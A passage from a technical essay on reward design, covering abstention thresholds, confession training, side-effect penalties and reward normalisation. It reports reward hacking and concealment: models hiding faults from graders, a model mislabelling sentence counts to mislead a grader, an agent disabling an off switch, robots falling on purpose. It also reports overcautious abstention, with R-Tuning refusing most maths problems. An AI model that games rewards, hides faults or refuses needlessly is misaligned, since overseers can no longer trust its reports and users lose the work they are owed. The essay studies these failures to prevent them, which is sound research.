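and abstaining is worth −a. Answering scores higher when p(1 + w) − w > −a, which is the same as

p > (w − a) / (1 + w)

Guessing scores higher than abstaining only above this threshold. With w = 1, the threshold is 50% when there is no penalty for abstaining (a = 0), 25% when a = 0.5, and 0 when a = 1. In the last case, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher than abstaining.

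In that last case, the two penalties cancel completely. Before either was added, a right answer scored 1 and everything else scored 0. With both at full size, a right answer still scores 1 and everything else scores −1. The new score is twice the old score, minus 1, so it ranks every behaviour the same way.

They could restore the threshold by raising the penalty for wrong answers. To keep it at a chosen level t, they need

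w = (t + a) / (1 − t)

Keeping the threshold at 50% after adding a refusal penalty of 0.5 means doubling the other penalty, w, from 1 to 2. Keeping it at 90% means raising w from 9 to 14. So whoever adds a refusal penalty has to know about w and change it too.

Penalising only needless refusals would avoid the problem, since the threshold would stay the same wherever the assistant doesn't know the answer. But the scorer has to identify which refusals were needless. If it wrongly penalises half of the justified refusals by 0.5 each, the average penalty on a justified refusal is 0.25, and the threshold falls to 37.5%.

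Much of the field starts from the original reward, with no penalty for wrong answers and no credit for abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why models keep making plausible false statements (hallucinations) despite training meant to remove them. They prove that when a test scores every response 1 or 0 and abstentions always get 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way, while the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know". When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

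Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the formula above with a = 0. They list penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The middle one looks like a slip, because the formula gives 3 for 75%, and a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds. (It is an easy mistake to make, and a developer who copied the number would get more guessing than intended.)

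Kalai and colleagues make a mathematical argument about tests, and training rewards can differ from tests, sometimes for the worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models, which learn to grade answers from human preferences, inherit people's liking for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A composite reward that includes such a model may therefore contain a penalty for abstaining that nobody specified. If that penalty is 0.2, a wrong-answer penalty of 1 makes answering score better than abstaining above 40% confidence, instead of the 50% its designer intended.

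The best direct evidence from training comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used group comparison to train two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions, and varied the reward for abstaining. A right answer always earned 1 and a wrong one always lost 1, so w = 1. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, the benchmark used in training, when the model could read retrieved documents. The thresholds come from the formula above, and the shares of right answers are derived from the paper's truthfulness score, which is the share right minus the share wrong.

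| Reward for abstaining | Threshold by the formula | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The untrained model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, and abstained on about 8%. When training penalized abstaining as much as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, that model was wrong nearly every time. The model trained with no penalty for abstaining was wrong on 15.5% of them and abstained on the other 84.5%.

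Every step down the table goes in the direction the formula predicts, but the sizes fit less well. Between −1 and −0.5, the model's abstention rate rose by 15.2 percentage points and its share of right answers fell by 2.6 points, so roughly 17% of the answers it gave up would have been right. That is between the two thresholds, 0 and 25%. Between 0 and +0.5, the same calculation gives 63%, again between the thresholds. But between −0.5 and 0 it gives 13%, where the formula predicts 25% to 50%. These calculations are rough because the results come from separate training runs, whose answers may differ in ways other than how often the model abstains. The formula also assumes that the model can perfectly judge its own chance of being right.

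Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best. Their truthfulness score makes that result likely because it uses the same values as the neutral training reward, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If a user valued an abstention at half a right answer, the run trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. The results are good evidence that the abstention reward sets how often a model guesses, but the right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

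The paper also shows why a developer might want to penalise a model for abstaining. R-Tuning, one of its comparison methods, trains a model on examples in which the correct response to a question beyond its knowledge is "I don't know". After R-Tuning on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, whereas it had solved 83.0% before the training. The model trained with the neutral reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. R-Tuning uses no reward, so stacked penalties can't have caused the excessive abstention.

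In another experiment, they added a second reward term with the same aim as the first. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked a question as beyond the model's knowledge if every answer was wrong. On the marked questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response lost 1. Adding this term to the reward that treats abstentions like wrong answers cut hallucinations on CRAG from 39.5% to 30.6%. Adding it to the neutral reward raised them from 19.4% to 21.9% and lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7. With the neutral reward, the term also did not reduce hallucinations on average across four benchmarks.

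They attribute this to the marks, which they fixed before training while the model's knowledge kept changing. The rule also has a built-in conflict, because even a right answer to a marked question loses 1. A model that has since learnt the answer, or found it in a retrieved document, is trained not to give it, while the neutral reward still gives 1 for right answers to all other questions. The extra term helped when the reward gave no incentive to abstain, but interfered when it already gave one.

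### When admitting a fault costs more than hiding it

A penalty can apply only to a fault the judge detects. Some faults are clear from the answer, but others can be detected only if the model reports them. For example, the research assistant might base a claim on a summary because it could not open the full article. If it adds a note saying this, the judge of unsupported claims penalizes it because of the note. If it leaves the note out, the judge may never detect the problem.

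Let V be the cost of the fault when the assistant reports it. If the assistant hides it, the scorer finds it with probability d and then charges V plus an extra H for the concealment. Hiding therefore costs d(V + H) on average. Reporting is cheaper when V < d(V + H), or

H > V(1 − d) / d

With d = 0.2, the extra penalty for hiding, H, must be more than four times V. If V is 1, H must exceed 4, and if further penalties on the same fault raise V to 2, H must exceed 8.

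The problem can appear even when the penalty for concealment, H, stays the same. Suppose the developers set H at 5 when V was 1. Hiding a fault then drew an average penalty of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and reporting it drew 1, so reporting was the better choice. After V doubles, the average penalty for hiding is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 and the penalty for reporting is 2. Every new penalty on the underlying fault adds its full amount to the penalty for an honest report, but only a fifth of that amount to the average penalty for hiding. Overlapping detectors have the same effect. If three of them raise the penalty for a reported fault from 0.3 to 0.9, the H needed to keep reporting the better choice rises from 1.2 to 3.6.

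Penalties this large may not take full effect. If the total reward can't go below zero, as in Tai and colleagues' recipe, an answer worth 1 can't lose more than 1. At d = 0.2, hiding a fault then leaves at least 0.8 on average, because the fault goes undetected four times in five. Reporting it leaves 1 − V, so reporting leaves more only if V is below 0.2, however large H is.

Raising d would help, because the required H falls quickly as detection improves. At d = 0.5, H only has to exceed V. But detection is hard in the cases where a report would be most useful.

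The other way out is to remove the penalty for reporting a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a proof of concept. After the model answers, the developer can use a system message to request a confession, a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or hard judgement calls. A separate reward model grades the report on completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties, and that grade never affects the reward for the main answer. Admitting a fault therefore carries no penalty, so V in the inequality is zero, and any positive H is enough as long as the grader sometimes catches a false report.

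Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes four of the OpenAI researchers on the idea. They compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned from the bad behaviour. The aim is to get information, and the graders of the main answer can still penalise any bad behaviour they find themselves.

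In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled each sentence with the required count, whether or not it had that many words, which could mislead a grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time, and 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, and not to an attempt to mislead.

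In a second, more direct test of the incentive, OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool, for both answers and confessions. The answers' scores rose with the weak grader and fell with a stronger one. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had not complied. Honesty was apparently the easiest way to get a high confession score, even from a weak grader. OpenAI's explanation is that an account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing false one. That may be less true of a more capable model, and OpenAI describes the work as limited in scale.

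Confessions don't prevent the faults they report. They also go unpenalised only while nobody feeds them back into the main reward. A developer who learns from confessions that the assistant often cites pages it hasn't opened will be tempted to subtract reward whenever a confession mentions this, which would bring back V.

Some developers also avoid grading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. A penalty on the written reasoning could train the model to leave that intention out.

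### When the penalty counts the task itself

An agent can do damage while pursuing its goal, and it is impossible to list every kind of damage in advance, so researchers have tried to penalise change in general. But completing the task also requires change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of an agent crossing a room, which shouldn't break the vase in its path, and an agent making an omelette, which has to break eggs. A general penalty on change penalises breaking the eggs as well as breaking the vase.

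At each step, their agent receives

r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase, but not the large gain from making the omelette. The choice of baseline turns out to matter as much as the weight.

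An obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when the dish reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent loses reward. It can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

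A second possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But with this baseline, the agent can score higher by undoing the result of its task. In another grid world, a vase is travelling along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the 20-step episode ends. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and the agent rescues the vase with 18 steps to go. If it then stays put, it ends with 32. If it puts the vase back after two steps and lets it break, it ends with about 48.

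In this case, a single detector penalizes the agent for the same change again at every later step. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a stepwise baseline, adapted from Turner and colleagues' work, which compares the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it earns the reward for that change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed damage, such as when the agent places a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it two steps later, they also compare how the two states would unfold if the agent did nothing further.

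They combined these baselines with different measures of change. Their own measure, relative reachability, asks how easily the agent could get to each possible state from where it is now, compared with the baseline state. It is the average loss over all states:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can certainly reach s from x and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R(x, s) gets smaller the more steps the agent needs to get from x to s. Attainable utility is a similar measure based on how much reward the agent could still earn under a range of goals.

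The results are averaged over 20 runs, on a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour). In the sushi world, an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the do-nothing baseline. These penalties were designed to make the agent safer, but they made it behave worse than it did with no penalty. The stepwise baseline did well in both worlds.

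A different penalty weight wouldn't have helped. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight, β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each world and kept the best. In the sushi world, the agent earns the same reward of 50 whether it takes the dish or leaves it, so even a tiny penalty determines its choice. The vase agent has no more reward to earn once it has rescued the vase, so even a tiny penalty also determines whether it puts the vase back.

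In the third environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Both moves make the exact starting state unreachable, so a simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline reaches its maximum of 1 either way, and the agent gets no extra penalty for the additional damage of pushing the box into the corner. That measure failed with all three baselines. Relative reachability and attainable utility nearly reached the best possible performance, because a box in a corner puts more states out of reach than a box to one side.

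Two fixes can also conflict. Relative reachability can count only losses, as in the formula above, or every difference from the baseline, including gains. With the do-nothing baseline and no discounting, an agent penalized only for losses leaves the rescued vase alone. But in a test with an off switch, that agent disabled the switch so that it could reach its goal. An agent penalized for every difference left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that counting every difference can hinder changes that the designers want. Their off-switch results don't cover the stepwise baseline, which has a different weakness. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

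These worlds are tiny, and the learner had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They show which behaviour each penalty favours, but testing many penalty weights in a larger environment gives a better idea of what tuning can achieve. SafeLife is a set of puzzle levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, reports on agents trained in SafeLife with many different weights on a side-effect penalty.

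In one task, the agents had to create new patterns in marked squares, with fragile existing patterns in the way. The final score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length / 1000) − 200 × side effects

If the reward runs from 0 to 1, as the formula suggests, a perfect result adds 75 points, and a side-effect measure of 0.375 cancels them. Some agents earned a moderately high reward and others had few side effects, but none did both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, whatever the weight. An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores 0, so by the designers' own measure it would have been better not to act.

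Removing patterns was easier, and the agents generally scored well above zero. Small weights made little difference to either reward or safety. At a weight of about 0.35 the reward collapsed, and at slightly higher weights the side effects fell close to zero, which looks like the inaction trap. No weight struck a useful balance, because the agents became safer only after they had stopped doing the task well. The power penalty on the Solo12 robot, by contrast, reduced accuracy gradually. A developer who tried only weights of 0.1 and 0.2 in SafeLife would have had no warning of what happens at 0.4.

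The third task was to find the exit of a maze-like level. One region held fragile green patterns and another held robust yellow ones that repair themselves after a disturbance, so a safe agent would walk through the yellow region. For this task, the sweep varied the discount factor as well as the weight. The discount factor had stayed fairly low for pattern creation, at 0.97, again because of a penalty on the task's own results. Agents that were still exploring tended to create a pattern, earn a reward and then destroy the pattern by accident. If creation earns 1 and destruction 20 steps later loses 1, the two together are worth 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46, at the moment of creation. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth about 0.18. Without discounting, they are worth nothing, so an agent would have no reason to create a pattern.

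Navigation has no such rewards. Raising the discount factor, which might have helped agents find distant exits, had only a weak effect on the score. The penalty weight mattered much more. Larger weights reduced the side effects, but these remained substantial, and the agents did not reliably learn at any weight to avoid the fragile patterns and go through the robust ones. A heavier penalty increased the punishment for damage but did not help the agents tell which patterns they could safely cross.

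## When processing the total reward removes a penalty's effect

So far, the learner has received every penalty at the size its designers chose. But training code usually processes the total reward before the learner uses it. The code may end the attempt, scale a step's reward down, replace a negative total with zero, or rescale the scores within a group of answers. All four operations solve real problems, but each can reduce a penalty's effect below what its weight suggests, sometimes to nothing.

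### Ending the attempt early

A simulated robot usually gets a fixed number of steps per attempt, and the simulator ends the attempt early if the robot falls. After a fall, the robot receives no more reward, but it also receives no more penalties.

Suppose (with invented numbers and no discounting) that a walking robot earns 0.10 a step and loses 0.05 for energy use, 0.04 for jerky movement and 0.04 for slipping feet. Its net reward is −0.03 a step, or −6 over 200 steps. A fall ends the episode with a one-off penalty of 2, so falling immediately gives a higher total reward than walking whenever at least 67 steps remain.

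The three step penalties cause this only in combination. With only the energy penalty, the robot would gain 10 over the 200 steps, and with any two of the three it would still gain 2 or 4. The third penalty turns the total per step negative, so a fall penalty that had been large enough no longer stops the robot from falling to end the attempt early. A developer who sees robots falling on purpose will probably raise the fall penalty. Raising it to 7 would work here, but an attempt of 1,000 steps would need a fall penalty above 30. Lowering any one of the step penalties by a little more than 0.03 would work for attempts of any length.

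Discounting shrinks the losses that a fall avoids. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses about 2.6 over the 200 steps, so falling still scores higher. With 0.98, it loses about 1.5, and staying upright scores higher. But discounting also makes it worthwhile to delay penalties as long as possible, which is why *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* includes a waiting penalty.

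A language model can end its attempt at any point by finishing its answer. If the research assistant loses reward for each search and each extra token, it can expect a higher total reward from stopping whenever the remaining penalties would outweigh what it could still gain.

Some training code treats time-outs differently from failures. *Light-Loco-Parkour* uses a value function, a learnt estimate of the reward that the robot will still collect from its current state. When an attempt reaches its time limit, the code marks it as a time-out and adds the estimate for the final state, as if the attempt had continued. A contact of more than 1 newton on the torso counts as a failure and ends the attempt without adding an estimate. The time limit therefore doesn't cut off future penalties, but a fall still does, so training can still favour falling when the expected future reward is low enough.

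A policy also isn't penalised for anything that happens after an attempt ends. *Advanced Skills* describes a policy that jumps or leans towards the target at the last moment. In simulation, the reset hides the crash that follows, but a real robot has no reset to prevent it. The robot in the paper collects its task reward over a set period at the end of the attempt, apparently to prevent this trick.

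### Constraints that shrink the reward

Designers can also use endings deliberately to enforce limits. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to move its gripper to a commanded position and orientation under lunar gravity. The robot must stay within limits on joint torque, walking speed, leg posture, foot impact and more. When it exceeds one, the training code computes a number δ between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability that the rewards stop there. The code then multiplies the reward for that step and all later steps by (1 − δ). Soft limits can raise δ to at most 0.25. Hard limits, such as those on falls and collisions, set it to 1, so the robot loses all its future reward.

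This works well if the reward is positive. But most robot rewards also contain ordinary penalties, and the factor shrinks those too. Let r⁺ be the task reward, ψ a quantity that the designers want to keep low, such as power use, and λ its weight. The step is then worth

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ)

If r⁺ = 0.4 and λψ = 0.6, the step scores −0.2 when the robot respects every limit, −0.15 at δ = 0.25, and 0 at δ = 1, so breaking a limit improves the score.

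Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this happens where it does the most harm, because the penalised quantities tend to rise with the limited ones. The robot's power use grows with joint torque and joint speed, which are both limited, so its power penalty is scaled down when it uses the most power. At δ = 1 the penalty disappears, and a small excess and a huge one get the same score.

They conclude that this formulation gives the robot an incentive to break limits. That is right for the numbers above, but it depends on the sign of the total reward. With r⁺ = 0.8 and the same penalty, the step's reward is 0.2 at δ = 0 and 0 at δ = 1, so the violation loses reward. Since the factor also applies to later steps, a violation increases the return only when the rewards from that step onwards add up to less than zero. Falling increased the return under much the same condition. A designer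 can therefore add limits of this kind to a reward with one or two small penalties and see them work, then find that they encourage violations after adding a few more penalties.

Their remedy is to use no negative terms. The robot gets a bonus for using less power, equal to w × e^(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This bonus is largest at zero power and falls towards zero as power rises. Smooth movement and stability also get bounded bonuses. The reward at every step is then at least zero, so multiplying it by (1 − δ) can never increase it.

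Even with this remedy, the bonus vanishes at δ = 1 just as the penalty did, so the robot still has no reason to save power on that step. It does now lose reward for the violation itself. A robot that does nothing also earns the bonuses for avoiding faults. Under the published weights, standing perfectly still earns a reward of 1.15 per second for low power and smooth movement, plus some reward for stability.

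If the falling robot's three penalties were replaced with bonuses of the same size for avoiding each fault, walking with all three faults would earn 0.10 a step instead of losing 0.03. The robot would no longer gain by falling to end the attempt. But standing still and avoiding every fault would earn 0.13 a step, where it used to earn 0. Standing still would beat walking by 0.03 a step, just as it did with the penalties, so the inaction trap would remain.

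The lunar robot avoided that problem, probably because its task reward can reach 5 per second, while all its bonuses together can reach at most 1.55. But the task reward is close to zero when the target is far away, so training begins with nearby targets. The designers also raise the maximum δ for soft limits from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, to keep the policy from settling on overly cautious behaviour early.

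They then trained three more policies with some limits removed and measured the fraction of time each policy spent beyond each limit. Three of the seven soft limits are enough to show the pattern.

| Time spent beyond the limit on | All limits | No speed limit | No posture limit | No soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body speed | 11.58% | 21.79% | 12.78% | 22.66% |
| Leg posture | 6.45% | 7.94% | 52.91% | 38.60% |
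| Knee torque | 0.006% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 13.92% |

Each limit mostly controls its own quantity. In one odd interaction, leg posture was worse when only its own limit was removed than when all the soft limits were removed, so the remaining limits seem to have pushed the legs into unusual positions. The policy with all the limits had average errors of 3.22 centimetres and 6.83 degrees, and it broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated attempts.

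None of the runs compares penalties with bonuses, so the case for bonuses rests on the algebra.

The method also avoids the overlapping penalties described earlier. When the robot breaks several limits in the same step, δ is the largest of the individual values, not their sum, so one fault can't be penalised three times. But a robot that is already walking too fast, with δ at 0.2, can also exceed its posture limit without raising δ, as long as the posture violation alone would give 0.2 or less. The table doesn't suggest that the speed limit was hiding posture violations in this way. If it had been, removing it should have made the posture limit take effect more often and reduced the posture violations, but they rose slightly. This is weak evidence because the table has only one policy per column.

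### Floors and caps

A floor is a simpler way to keep the total from going negative. The code released with *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), known as legged_gym, trains thousands of simulated robots at once. LeggedGym-Ex, a later toolkit in the same line, multiplies each reward term by its weight, adds the results and, if the option only_positive_rewards is on, replaces a negative total with zero (*Developing Custom Reward Functions*). The option is on by default, and 12 of the 15 available reward terms are penalties (*legged_robot_config.py*).

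The documentation gives no reason for the option, but the falling robot supplies one. With a floor at zero, no step can lose reward, so a fall never saves any. The robot nets 0 a step instead of −0.03, and even a small penalty for falling is enough to keep it upright. (The code has to subtract that penalty after applying the floor, or the floor may erase it.)

The floor's drawback is that it weakens the penalties. The robot earns 0.10 a step and loses 0.09 for energy use and jerky movement, so a 0.04 penalty for slipping feet takes away only the remaining 0.01. A fourth penalty would then have no effect, whatever its weight. A step can't lose more than it would have earned, so a single violent jerk with a penalty of 5 loses only 0.10. The floor also applies most often early in training, when the robot walks badly and earns little. Many different ways of walking badly then score exactly zero,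 so the robot can't learn from the reward which is less bad.

A floor on the total reward for a whole attempt has the same weakness. If the judge grades a stock reply at 0, Tai and colleagues' penalty for giving up early has no effect, because their total can't go below zero. The penalty can lower the total only when the judge gives partial credit. For example, it would reduce the reward for a polite admission of failure from 0.2 to 0.1.

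Designers can limit the penalties instead of processing the total. One entry in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of solutions to a challenge with a simulated walking skeleton, began with a reward that barely penalised standing still, and the agents stood still. The entrants multiplied that penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. Standing still now scored slightly below zero, while moving at the correct speed still earned 10. They then added penalties for straight knees, crossed legs, a pelvis facing the wrong way and other faults, and capped the sum of these new penalties at 9.

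That cap is well placed. A skeleton that moves at the correct speed and incurs every added penalty in full still earns 1, while one that stands still scores below zero. The reward margin between them is more than 10 before the added penalties, which can't exceed 9, so no combination of those penalties can make standing still the better choice. Once the cap is reached, further faults don't lower the reward. The entrants may not have chosen the cap for this reason, as they mention only keeping the final reward between −11 and 10.

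The same entrants used only penalties because, in their trials, bonuses led the agent to pursue "fake rewards". This is the opposite of the rule used for the lunar robot. Both teams had good reasons, since an agent can escape penalties by ending the attempt and can collect bonuses without doing the task.

Capping one term can also make learning easier. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) trained controllers for the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum, and for a Franka robot arm while varying a coefficient β, presumably the weight of the velocity penalty. At low values, training succeeded with or without a cap on the velocity term. Where training failed without a cap, a cap of 4 restored much of the performance. The paper attributes this to the cap trimming extreme returns, which makes the value function more accurate. Its results also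 indicate that these stabilisation tasks don't need a velocity penalty, so the cap may have helped partly by weakening a penalty that was too strong.

Floors do the least damage when they apply to a single bonus. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a correct answer earns a bonus if it scores above average on a measure of gradient alignment. A floor at zero keeps the bonus from becoming a penalty for correct answers that score below average, so they all get zero and it no longer distinguishes between them. But the penalty for bad formatting is outside the floor and still counts in full for both right and wrong answers.

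### Rescaling the scores within a group

The fourth operation applies only to group comparison. If the reward has several terms, the code can normalise either their sum or each term separately, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread.

This example uses invented scores for four answers to one question. Two are right and two are wrong, and the right ones have lost more points to penalties.

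| Answer | Correctness | Penalties | Sum | Advantage, normalising the sum | Advantage, normalising each column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −6 | −5 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.39 | +0.34 |
| C | 1 | −4 | −3 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −2 | +0.28 | −0.55 |

The sums have an average of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80. Answer A is 2.5 below the average, so its advantage is −2.5 / 1.80 = −1.39, and we calculate the others the same way. Both wrong answers get positive advantages, so training makes wrong answers more frequent.

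Each column can be normalised before the two are added. Correctness has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so right answers get +1 and wrong ones −1. The penalties have an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so they become −1.34, +1.34, −0.45 and +0.45. The last column of the table shows the sums, which average +0.11 for right answers and −0.11 for wrong ones.

The penalties were too large for a correctness reward of 1, so wrong answers already had higher sums than right ones before normalisation. Normalising the sum didn't cause this, because subtracting an average and dividing by a positive number keeps the sums in the same order. The second method changes the weights. It divides the penalties by 2.24 and correctness by 0.5, so correctness counts for about 4.5 times as much, relative to the penalties, as the designers specified. Even then, answer B, which is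 wrong but has no penalties, scores higher than answer A, which is right.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed the second method for language models, under the full name group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation. The paper addresses a different loss of information. In a group of two answers, dividing the total reward by its spread hides the size of the gap between them. An answer that satisfies two rewards therefore gets the same push over an answer that satisfies neither as one that satisfies a single reward would. Normalising each reward first gives the answer that satisfies both twice the push. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

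Another of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work as stated. Three answers each have a total of 1, which the first two earn on the first reward and the third earns on the second. Liu and colleagues write that their method would yield non-zero advantages. Each reward does have non-zero advantages, but the two sets are opposites and add up to zero for every answer. Two equally weighted rewards with a constant sum always cancel like this, under either method.

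Their experiments are more informative than the counting argument. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. They averaged five runs of each method. Normalising the sum gave 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format on a tool-calling benchmark, and GDPO gave 32.8% and 80.7%. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread gave 29.3% accuracy, and no answers had the correct format.

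The reward in the second experiment is closer to a penalty. Models solved maths problems and earned 1 for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, which ranks answers exactly as a penalty of 1 for exceeding the limit would. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than normalising the summed reward in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the claim that it outperforms in all settings does not hold for accuracy. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons.

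Both methods reduced accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% of the problems before this training, 50.2% after training on the normalised sum and 53.1% after GDPO. The other two models also lost accuracy. With both methods, the models learned the easier length term first, earning nearly its full reward within about 100 training steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO.

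Reducing the weight of the length reward hardly helped. The share of overlong answers barely changed at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With that change, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 57.7% of the AIME problems, more than the untrained model, and 12.3% of its answers were too long, compared with 85.6% before training. With the normalised sum, the same change gave 53.3% solved and 29.2% too long.

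The third experiment measures the effect of adding a reward to the stack. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write code, rewarding it for passing tests and for short, correct programs, then trained it again with a third reward for code that runs without errors. The table gives the share of tests passed.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Normalised sum, two rewards | Normalised sum, three | GDPO, two rewards | GDPO, three |
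|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 28.1% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 46.5% | 68.1% | 69.5% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 28.1% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 45.1% |

With the new term, GDPO cut the share of buggy programs on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share fell on the other three benchmarks too. But its programs passed fewer tests on all four, and GDPO's lead over the normalised sum nearly disappeared. This may be because a program that runs but does nothing useful still earns the reward for running without errors, and GDPO gives that reward as much influence as the reward for passing tests. GDPO still produced fewer buggy and overlong programs than the normalised sum with the same three rewards.

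Other developers have adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, repeats the argument about lost information. Neither paper independently tests whether the method beats a normalised sum with well-chosen weights.

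### Why a collapsed policy stays collapsed

Group comparison learns only from differences, so it matters which term supplies them. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is a score for what the agent did along the way (negative for penalties) and β is its weight. Within a group, the variance, or squared standard deviation, is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

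The last term contains the covariance, which is negative when successful attempts lose more to penalties than failed ones. For the four answers above, with β = 1, the variance of the total reward is 0.25 + 5 − 2 = 3.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.80. The penalty term is 5 and the correctness term is only 0.25, so training on this group mostly teaches the model to avoid penalties. Right answers earn more total reward than wrong ones on average only if Var(O) is larger than −βCov(O, Φ), which here requires β < 0.25. Comparing margin and load gives the same threshold, since right answers earn 1 more for correctness and lose 4β more to penalties.

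If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, Var(O) and the covariance are both zero. Only β²Var(Φ) is left, so the rewards differ only because of the penalties. Li and Shi treat the two cases as symmetrical because outcome rewards provide no learning signal in either, but the consequences differ. Among correct answers, the one with the fewest penalties is usually the best, but among failures it may well be the stock reply. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their length reward only to correct answers, which makes it zero for every answer in a group of failures.

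Dividing by the spread makes the situation worse, because it removes the size of the penalty from the calculation. Suppose the research assistant has nearly collapsed. In a group of eight answers, seven are stock replies that score 0, and one does the research and scores x. The average is x/8 and the standard deviation is |x|√7/8, so the research answer's advantage is

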